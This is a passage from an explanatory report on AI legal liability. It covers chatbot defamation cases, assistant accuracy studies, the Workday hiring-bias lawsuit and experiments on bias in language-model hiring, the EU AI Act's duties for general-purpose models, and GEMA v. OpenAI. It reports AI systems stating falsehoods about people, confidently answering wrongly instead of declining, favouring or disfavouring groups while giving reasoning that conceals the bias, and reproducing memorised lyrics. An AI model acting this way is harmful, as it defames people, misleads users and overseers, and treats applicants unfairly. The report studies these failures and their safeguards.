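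Starbuck's stronger point is that he had warned Google. He complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and his letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 statements. A public figure has to prove that responsible people at the company knew a statement was false or were reckless about whether it was true, which is difficult when software writes a new sentence for each user. A specific complaint can give them that knowledge. James Keene, a former FBI informant, makes a similar argument in a federal suit in Illinois. He says that AI Overviews kept describing him as a prisoner serving a life sentence long after he complained. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a judge let part of his case proceed in September.

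The Munich Regional Court went further on 28 May 2026, holding Google directly liable for AI Overviews about the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond. Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to the companies' names, and the resulting summary began by affirming that the company was known for dubious business practices. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* explains that the AI had confused the publishers with other companies.

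Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the judges rejected both arguments because the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement rather than a list of other people's statements. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* puts the maximum fine for breaking the order at €250,000 per violation. The order is a preliminary injunction, and Google said it would appeal.

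English law may be harder for claimants. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) notes that a claimant in England and Wales has to show serious harm to their reputation. That would be difficult if the only person who read the statement did not believe it.

### How often assistants are wrong

The largest study of assistants' answers about the news came from the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and rated about 3,000 answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing and context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as citing a page that did not support the claim, appeared in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%.

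The 20% figure is the better guide to false statements, since an answer with a bad citation can still be true. News is also a hard test because facts change daily. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, as assistants compete with them for readers. Companies have since replaced the models the broadcasters tested.

In November 2025, the research firm Artificial Analysis published a newer test, which measures whether models decline questions they would otherwise get wrong. Models answer 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics without searching the web. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero. At launch, nearly all the models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and only three scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro, released that week, answered a record 53% correctly. On the rest, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so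 it was wrong on about 41% of all the questions.

These questions are deliberately difficult, so the results do not predict how often an airline's chatbot will misstate a fare. A deployer has to measure that itself by having staff check a random sample of real answers against the company's rules.

### Building a chatbot that makes fewer false statements

For a company like Air Canada, the most useful safeguard is to have the chatbot answer from approved documents. The software searches the company's current policies for passages that match the question, and the model writes its answer from those passages alone. If the search finds nothing relevant, the chatbot declines to answer or passes the customer to an employee. For a few important rules, such as refund deadlines, the company can show the approved text word for word.

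The method reduces errors but does not eliminate them, since the software may find the wrong passage or the model may misread the right one. Stanford researchers tested legal research tools that use this method in 2024 and got false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. The Munich summary also drew on web pages, but they were about the wrong companies.

Citations let readers check an answer, but only if they follow the link and the page supports the claim. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct rule, but Moffatt still lost money. Rivers did not accept that customers should have to compare one part of a website with another. A company can use a second model to check each sentence against the cited passage before the customer sees the answer.

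Transferring a customer from a chatbot to an employee helps only if the employee volunteers information the customer doesn't know to ask for. Moffatt called Air Canada before flying and learned roughly how large the discount was, but there is no evidence that the employee explained when to apply for it. Staff who take over should see the chatbot's answers so they can correct any mistakes.

Correction channels matter most to people like Walters, who do not use the product. Anyone a chatbot describes should be able to report a false claim without an account, and a person should then investigate it. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search after the publishers' formal warning still returned a similar summary.

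Correcting a model is harder than correcting a web page, because a slightly different question may bring the false claim back. A developer can block answers that link the person to the accusation, then test the block with many wordings. A cruder method is to block the name altogether. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over its false claim that he had been in prison for bribery. This blocked the false claim, but also true answers about him and anyone else named Brian Hood.

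### Do warnings change what people believe?

Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. A Utah man sued over AI Overviews that allegedly accused him of sex crimes, and his complaint says that friends, relatives and strangers believed the summary and that some refused to hear his explanation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* (2026). The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac says he lost a concert because the organisers had read a summary that falsely called him a convicted sex offender. The organisers later apologised. Google warns on its help pages that AI responses may include mistakes, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. No court has tested either man's claims, and lawsuits would not include readers who ignored a false summary.

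In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery, telling people that an AI had written a reply lowered their trust in it but not its influence on them. Warnings inside the answer seem to work better. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some of the wrong answers. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant.

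One likely reason is that a general notice is the same on every answer. Suppose an assistant gets 95 of 100 answers right. A user who takes the notice seriously has to check all 100 to find the five errors, and will probably soon stop. If the assistant instead expresses doubt about only ten answers, including four of the five errors, she can find those four by checking just ten answers. But she would also have more reason to trust the fifth error, because it came without a warning.

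## Workday: discrimination in automated hiring

Most job applicants see only a rejection and may never learn that software graded their application, whereas Jake Moffatt could later compare the Air Canada chatbot's answer with the airline's rules. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells personnel software to employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this, and no court has found that its tools discriminate.

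Workday's tools pose practically no catastrophic risk. One compares the skills in an applicant's CV with those in a job advertisement, which would not help anyone make a weapon. But a fault in such a tool can affect a great many people. Workday processed almost one million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.

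### What Mobley alleges

In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out Mobley's allegations. Like the judge in Garcia's case, she had to assume they were true. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday, and all had rejected him. One of the jobs closely matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. Another time, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no person had read his application.

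Software could infer Mobley's race and age from his CV, which showed that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He also claims that people with depression tend to do worse on the personality tests that some employers required.

A hundred rejections don't prove discrimination, since popular jobs attract hundreds of applicants and a candidate may have an ordinary weakness that every employer notices. But Mobley applied to jobs in many industries, and Lin considered the pattern enough for the case to continue.

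### The supplier as the employer's agent

Workday argued that the federal laws against job discrimination bind employers and employment agencies, and that it was only a software vendor. Those laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Lin ruled that a supplier can be liable as an agent if employers have handed it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers.

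The ruling does not make every software company an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and delete everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet is not an agent, because the employer alone made the choice. Mobley alleges that Workday's software itself recommends some candidates and rejects others.

Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical supplier that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know this. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the supplier were not liable either, no one would be liable for the intentional discrimination. Her ruling closes that gap in liability between developer and deployer, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that Workday's tools did what they allege.

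### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer sets its software to reject women. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral excludes many more people from one group than from another without adequate justification. For example, a minimum height requirement excludes more women than men, whatever the employer intended.

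Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because even a company that knows its product has unequal effects does not necessarily intend them. She allowed the claims of disparate impact to proceed. To prove them, the plaintiffs have to identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. An employer can still defend a practice that excludes more people of one race or sex by showing that the job requires it. If the practice excludes more older people, the employer only has to show that it was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

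Federal agencies adopted a rough test for disparities in 1978, known as the four-fifths rule. It divides one group's pass rate by that of the most successful group, and treats a result below 0.8 as a sign of a possible problem. Suppose a tool passes 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women:

30% / 50% = 0.6

The ratio is well below 0.8, so the employer should investigate. A ratio this low does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the job might require a licence that fewer of the women hold. If the tool had passed five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio would also be 0.6, but chance could easily explain it.

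### The case in December 2026

On 16 May 2025, Lin allowed a nationwide collective action over alleged age discrimination, a single lawsuit that people with similar claims can choose to join. The same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) opened it to people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its system had allegedly declined to recommend. The plaintiffs had to meet only a low standard, because the order's main effect was to let them notify others who could join. Workday had warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. An order of 7 October 2026 confirmed that more than 15,000 had joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

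Workday also argued that the federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026, HR Dive (2026) reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, but an appeals court could still overturn it later.

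In June, Lin let the plaintiffs bring claims under California law even for people who live and applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment.

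In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes based on race, sex, age and disability. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, reports that they calculated a gap between actual and expected rejections of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. A standard deviation is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, and courts often regard a gap of more than two or three as unlikely to be due to chance.

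These figures rule out chance if the analysis is sound, but they do not show how large the disparity is, because with enough applicants even a small difference can be many standard deviations. Suppose a tool passes 30% of 500,000 men and 28.4% of 500,000 women. The gap is about 18 standard deviations, but the ratio of the pass rates is 0.95, which is above four-fifths.

Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's main arguments: that employers switch on and configure the features themselves, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that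 had not.

That last argument could be damaging, because software that an employer never switched on cannot have caused that employer's rejections. But the comparison relies on individual applicants' accounts. It would be better to compare the gap between groups at employers that enabled the feature with the gap at employers that didn't, or to compare the gap at the same employer before and after it enabled the feature.

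There is even less evidence about age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged did not include it. It also says its tools are not trained to use or identify protected characteristics. Accidental discrimination is harder to detect without data on age, although leaving it out may prevent deliberate discrimination.

Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few would pay for experts to examine a hiring system over one job they didn't get.

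### Experiments on language models

Researchers can test for bias more directly by sending a model the same CV under different names. These experiments involve general language models, so they do not show whether Workday's tools discriminate.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar they are. They added names typical of Black and white men and women to more than 500 CVs, and compared the CVs with about 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. The 85.1% is a share of tests, not the chance that a white applicant would beat an equally qualified Black one.

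For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than comparable men, but scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

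In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, David Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 occupations and asked which candidate was better. He presented each pair twice with the names swapped, so differences between the CVs cancelled out. The models chose the candidate with the female name about 57% of the time. When they rated one CV at a time, the preference for women was negligible. Most of the models also tended to favour whichever candidate came first, a bias that a test of race and sex alone would miss.

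Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks made the task more realistic in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They asked models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether to interview a candidate. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate could remove most of the bias. The researchers then added a company name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, as a real employer might. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, and every significant bias favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men.

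Much of the conflict with Wilson and Caliskan probably arises because the studies tested different kinds of model. An embedding model measures similarity, so it can reproduce associations between names and occupations in its training text. Developers train chatbots further to avoid prejudice against women and minorities, and this training may overcorrect. However, An and colleagues also tested chatbots and found lower scores for Black men, so the kind of model cannot be the whole explanation. The studies also used different model versions, names, jobs and forms of question.

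An employer therefore has to test its own model with its own instructions and job advertisements. It cannot look up the direction of "AI bias" and compensate for it. A system card cannot replace the test because it covers only the model.

### Safeguards and their limits

**Matched applications**, as in these experiments, are the easiest test to run before a tool goes into use. They isolate the effect of a name, but they can miss disparate impact. Suppose a tool marks down every applicant with a gap in employment. It would give identical CVs the same score whatever the name, but it would still reject people who had taken time off for cancer treatment more often. To detect this, an employer also has to compare pass rates across groups of real applicants.

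Removing applicants' names prevents the crudest kind of bias, but a college, a graduation date or membership of a women's chess club can still reveal race, age or sex. Karvonen and Marks found that models inferred race from colleges. An employer could remove those details too, but some of them help show who can do the job.

Instructions against bias are easy to add, but the realistic tests showed that they can fail. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias, so a recruiter who read a sensible explanation for each rejection would have had no warning.

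Karvonen and Marks had more success with changes to the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes as it reads a text:

1. They gave the model simple examples that differed in race or sex, and measured how the internal numbers changed.
2. From these differences they found a direction that corresponded to race and another that corresponded to sex.
3. While the model read a real CV, they moved its position along each direction to a neutral middle value.

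This reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%, with little loss of general ability. But the method requires access to the model's internal workings, so an employer that rents a model through an API would have to rely on the developer to apply it. The experiments covered only race and sex. Age and disability may be harder to isolate because they affect a CV in many ways.

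An outside audit can measure the results of the whole system, but an average across employers can hide bias at individual ones. If a tool favours men at one employer and women at another, the combined ratio may show no disparity. The tool can also change after the audit, when the supplier updates the model or the employer alters a setting.

Telling applicants when employers use AI may lead more of them to challenge decisions. Insurance Journal reports that experts think there have been few lawsuits partly because many applicants don't know when AI is used. An appeal lets an applicant correct a mistake, such as software failing to recognise a foreign qualification. It won't reveal a disparity between groups, because no applicant can see one from a single decision.

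Workday emphasises human review, and says its customers "maintain full control" of hiring. Human review is a weaker safeguard if recruiters see the software's grades first. Workday's Candidate Skills Match reports each applicant to the employer as a strong, good, fair or low match. If a job attracts 500 applicants and a recruiter has time to read 50 applications, she will probably start with the strong matches and never read the low ones, even though a person makes every hiring decision.

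Reviewers may also adopt the software's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates without a biased recommendation, but followed severely biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. Anthropic's requirement of human review for decisions about livelihoods would therefore work better if reviewers judged some applications before seeing the model's rating.

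### When two kinds of fairness conflict

A company that wants a fair hiring tool has to choose a definition of fairness. One requires the same pass rate for each group, and another requires the same pass rate for the qualified applicants in each group. Both are reasonable, but a tool can rarely satisfy both if the groups differ in the share of applicants who are qualified.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the necessary experience. The employer can invite 80 people to interview.

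| | Men invited | Women invited | Qualified men invited | Qualified women invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invite everyone who is qualified | 50% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Invite equal shares of men and women | 40% | 40% | 80% | 100% |

The first policy treats all qualified people alike but fails the four-fifths test, with a ratio of 0.6. The second gives both groups the same pass rate, but the employer has to turn away ten qualified men and invite ten unqualified women. A more accurate model would not remove the conflict, since the first policy already makes no mistakes.

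The example assumes that the employer knows who is qualified. In practice, the employer may train the software on managers' past ratings, and if those managers underrated women, a tool that reproduces their ratings perfectly will underrate women too. An unequal pass rate is therefore a good reason to check whether the requirements predict performance. The employer may be able to narrow the gap by dropping an unnecessary requirement or advertising more widely. It generally can't set different cut-offs for men and women, because since 1991 federal law has prohibited adjusting employment test scores by race or sex.

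### What the law requires

Federal law does not require hiring software to be audited before it is used, though employers may be liable if the software discriminates. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give less priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order does not prevent private lawsuits like Mobley's, but it leaves applicants more dependent on them and on state and local law. The EU regulates hiring tools more strictly, classing them as high-risk.

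| Law | Applies from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 (enforcement) | An independent bias audit within the past year, a published summary, and notice to applicants at least ten business days before use |
| Colorado, 2026 law | 1 January 2027 | Notice, an explanation of an adverse decision, and a chance to correct data and seek human review |
| California, civil-rights rules | 1 October 2025 | No discriminatory use of automated systems, and four years of records |
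| California, privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | Notice, access to information about the decision, and a right to opt out, with exceptions |

New York's audits compare pass rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability, so they would not address two of Mobley's three claims. The city sets no minimum ratio between groups, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though this would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue. The law also covers only tools that largely determine the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualify. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18.

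The penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has rarely looked for violations. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

A law Colorado passed in 2024 would have gone much further, requiring employers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems. The legislature delayed it to June 2026 and then, in May, replaced it with a narrower law without that general duty. The new law's rights to an explanation and human review will help individuals contest decisions, but they are less likely to uncover a disparity across thousands of applicants.

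California's civil-rights rules do not require an audit either. They do make bias testing relevant in a lawsuit, so careful testing puts an employer in a better position. Much like Lin's ruling, they also cover agents that perform an employer's traditional functions. The records the rules require could supply some of the evidence the Workday plaintiffs lack.

The state's privacy rules, which bind larger businesses, apply when software fully or substantially replaces human decisions. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer understands the software's output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer whose recruiter never opens the lower-ranked applications would struggle to show that a person had decided to reject them.

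## The EU AI Act's duties for models below the systemic-risk threshold

The EU AI Act regulates specific uses of AI, as the American rules on hiring software do, but it also places duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build them into many products. Some of the duties apply to every general-purpose model, however little catastrophic risk it poses.

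### How the Act sorts models

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has no numerical threshold, so the European Commission set one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model ordinarily counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, even if its training took ten times as many operations. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations.

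A developer can estimate the figure by multiplying the model's parameters (its weights) by the tokens of training text, and then by six. Suppose a start-up in Lyon trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^23

This model is general-purpose, but its training took only about a twentieth of the computing power that would put it in the systemic-risk tier. The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*, current text). The Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the tier if its abilities or impact are equivalent. Developers of models in the tier have to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

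Systemic risk is a broader idea than catastrophic risk, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations is a tenth of California's. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above the EU threshold. A model can therefore belong to the EU's higher tier even if its developer judges that it poses little catastrophic risk. The Commission acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. A small model distilled from a very capable one may be more dangerous than the computing power used to train it suggests.

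### What every provider owes

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, including a company that has someone else develop the model and releases it under its own name:

- **Technical documentation:** The provider records how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and gives this to the authorities on request.
- **Information for companies that build on the model:** It has to explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for them to meet their own legal duties.
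- **A copyright policy:** The provider has to follow EU copyright law and, in particular, respect owners who have opted out of text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works.
- **A public summary of the training data:** This follows an official template. According to Pinsent Masons, it must list the websites that supplied the most data.

Only the last of these has to be public. A reporter or a patient has no right to see how often the Lyon model gives wrong answers about medicines, and a provider can release a model without a system card, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. But a software company that builds a medical assistant on the Lyon model can demand information about its limitations and complain to the EU's AI Office if it gets none.

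The list is also much narrower than Anthropic's old ASL-2 standard. It does not require a company to train its model to refuse harmful requests, to run a safety classifier or to give users a way to report bad answers. These safeguards depend instead on the Act's rules for particular uses, on other laws and on the company's own choices.

### Open models and modified models

Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train the model. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

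A model qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption only if anyone can obtain, use, change and redistribute it without paying, and the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use. Licences that limit use to research or require large companies to ask for separate permission do not qualify. Even free access can count as charging for the model if it is available only on a website that shows advertisements. The licence may, however, include proportionate restrictions against dangerous uses.

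A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Even then, the new provider has to document only its own changes and data.

Very few companies will reach that level. Suppose a company fine-tunes the Lyon model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, about as many examples as Betley and colleagues used to make GPT-4o give violent or illegal advice. That would take about 1.4 × 10^17 operations, roughly a millionth of the amount that would make the company a provider. The test sensibly spares small businesses from documenting a model they barely changed, but it doesn't account for the harm a modification can do.

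### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how a provider can meet its duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show the Commission another way of complying.

The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model. Signatories keep the form up to date, keep old versions for ten years and normally answer requests from companies that build on the model within 14 days. In the Copyright chapter, they promise not to bypass paywalls when collecting data, to avoid known piracy sites and to obey machine-readable opt-outs. They also promise to take measures against output that infringes copyright and to give rights holders a contact for complaints.

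The Safety and Security chapter is much longer and applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must state in advance how much risk they will accept, assess each model for dangers such as help with weapons or loss of human control, and report the results to the AI Office. The developer of the Lyon model could sign this chapter voluntarily but would have little reason to.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In July 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign. Meta's head of policy, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

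The four duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code, so they still bind Meta and xAI. Signing mostly affects how the Commission supervises a company. The Commission will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, while other companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission may also reduce a signatory's fine.

### Duties that depend on use

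The Act's other duties follow from what a product does, and they apply whether the model inside it is large or small. The Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026, changed several of the dates:

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices, such as inferring workers' emotions | Developers and deployers of AI systems | 2 February 2025 (2 December 2026 for the ban on intimate imagery) |
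| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | Developer of the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic text, sound and images so that software can detect them | Developer of the system | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Developers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
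| Meet the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Developers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's guidance on these duties, an AI agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. Under the same guidance, a picture can count as a deepfake even if the person in it never existed, provided the scene is realistic and the audience would take it for real.

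### From release to customer service to hiring

If the start-up in Lyon released its model through an API in January 2027, it would owe all four duties for general-purpose models. It would owe only the copyright policy and the training summary if it instead released the model under a genuine open-source licence.

In June 2027 a software firm in Ghent uses the model to build a customer-service bot, and a furniture chain puts the bot on its website. The start-up must give the software firm information about the model. The firm must design the bot so that customers know it is an AI, and must make its text detectable as machine-written. The chain has almost no duties under the Act, because answering customers' questions about furniture is not a high-risk use. The Act does not require the answers to be correct, so a bot that invented a refund rule, as Air Canada's did, could still comply, and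 the customer would have to rely on contract and consumer law.

In January 2028 the chain uses the same model to rank applicants for jobs in its shops. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidance treats ranking software as high-risk if its scores are the main basis for decisions, but not software that only looks for discriminatory wording in a job advertisement. Who owes the heaviest duties depends on how the chain came to use the model for hiring:

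- If the Ghent firm sells a hiring product, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system. It has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, design the product for human oversight, test its accuracy and register it in an EU database.
- If the firm advertises its bot for any office task and does not exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidance would treat hiring as one of the bot's intended purposes, so the firm owes the same duties.
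- If the firm sold the bot only for customer service and the chain repurposed it, the chain becomes the provider and takes on those duties itself.

In every case the chain is also the deployer. It has to assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using AI. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The start-up still owes only its original four duties, although a bias in its model may have led to the rejection.

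These rules go further than New York's in most respects, since they cover the tool's design as well as its results. But the Act generally lets the provider of a hiring tool check its own compliance, whereas New York requires an independent audit. The Omnibus also allows companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which could make disparities easier to find.

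A hiring tool already in use before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Ghent firm would therefore have a reason to launch its product in November 2027 and change it as little as possible afterwards.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

A model may reproduce a protected text years after its release, so the copyright risk remains even if the developer handled the training data carefully beforehand. GEMA, which manages rights for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics almost exactly when asked questions as simple as "What are the lyrics to the song?"

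OpenAI accepted that the lyrics were in the training data but argued that its models hold statistical patterns, not copies, and that users are responsible for what they request. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA. It held that OpenAI had copied the lyrics both in the models' parameters, from which anyone could retrieve them, and in ChatGPT's answers. BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* explains that the court held OpenAI responsible for the answers because OpenAI controlled how the system worked.

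The court granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. However, PwC Deutschland's *Urteil GEMA gegen Open AI* (2025) reports that the judges rejected a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them.

EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out, but the court held that this exception did not cover memorised lyrics. It considered the point too clear to need a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Court of Justice may still settle the question in a Hungarian case, C-250/25.

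OpenAI has appealed, arguing that the judges misunderstood how models work (Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026)). There was still no final decision on 31 July 2026 (Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*). That day the same Munich court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, which makes a music generator. That judgment is not yet final either. GEMA's prompts had included the original lyrics, the style and the title, but nothing about the melody or harmony (DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*). By contrast, a British court found in 2025 that an image model did not store Getty Images' pictures.

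The finding about answers is easier to defend than the finding about parameters, because a songwriter loses control of the text when a chatbot displays a whole verse on request, however the model produced it. The finding about parameters has larger consequences. If parameters count as a copy, a company that downloads an open model onto its own servers may be copying every song the model has memorised, even if no customer ever asks for one.

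An output filter compares each answer with the developer's index of protected texts as the model writes, and stops the answer when, say, 20 words in a row match. The filter will miss translations, altered lyrics and works missing from the index, and it may block a lawful quotation. It also leaves the memorised text in the model. The developer can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data or leaving the works out, or it can license the works. The furniture chain has a simpler safeguard, which is to limit its bot to questions about orders and furniture, since answering them does not require song lyrics.

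### Enforcement since August 2026

The four duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models, order changes, remove a model from the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, which include GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

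The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries and had not taken part in informal talks. The requests suggest that many developers had ignored one of the easier duties for a year while the Commission could not fine them, though they do not establish that anyone broke the law.

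The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could help it find out whether a company's private documentation is accurate, which outsiders cannot check.

Enforcement against ordinary products will probably be weaker. The AI Office supervises a chatbot if the same company made both the chatbot and its model, as with ChatGPT, but Belgian authorities would supervise the Ghent firm's bot. By March 2026, only eight member states had reported setting up a single point of contact for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The deadline was August 2025.

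### The Product Liability Directive

Fines go to public funds, not to injured users. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets those users claim compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. European claimants should therefore avoid much of the American dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product.

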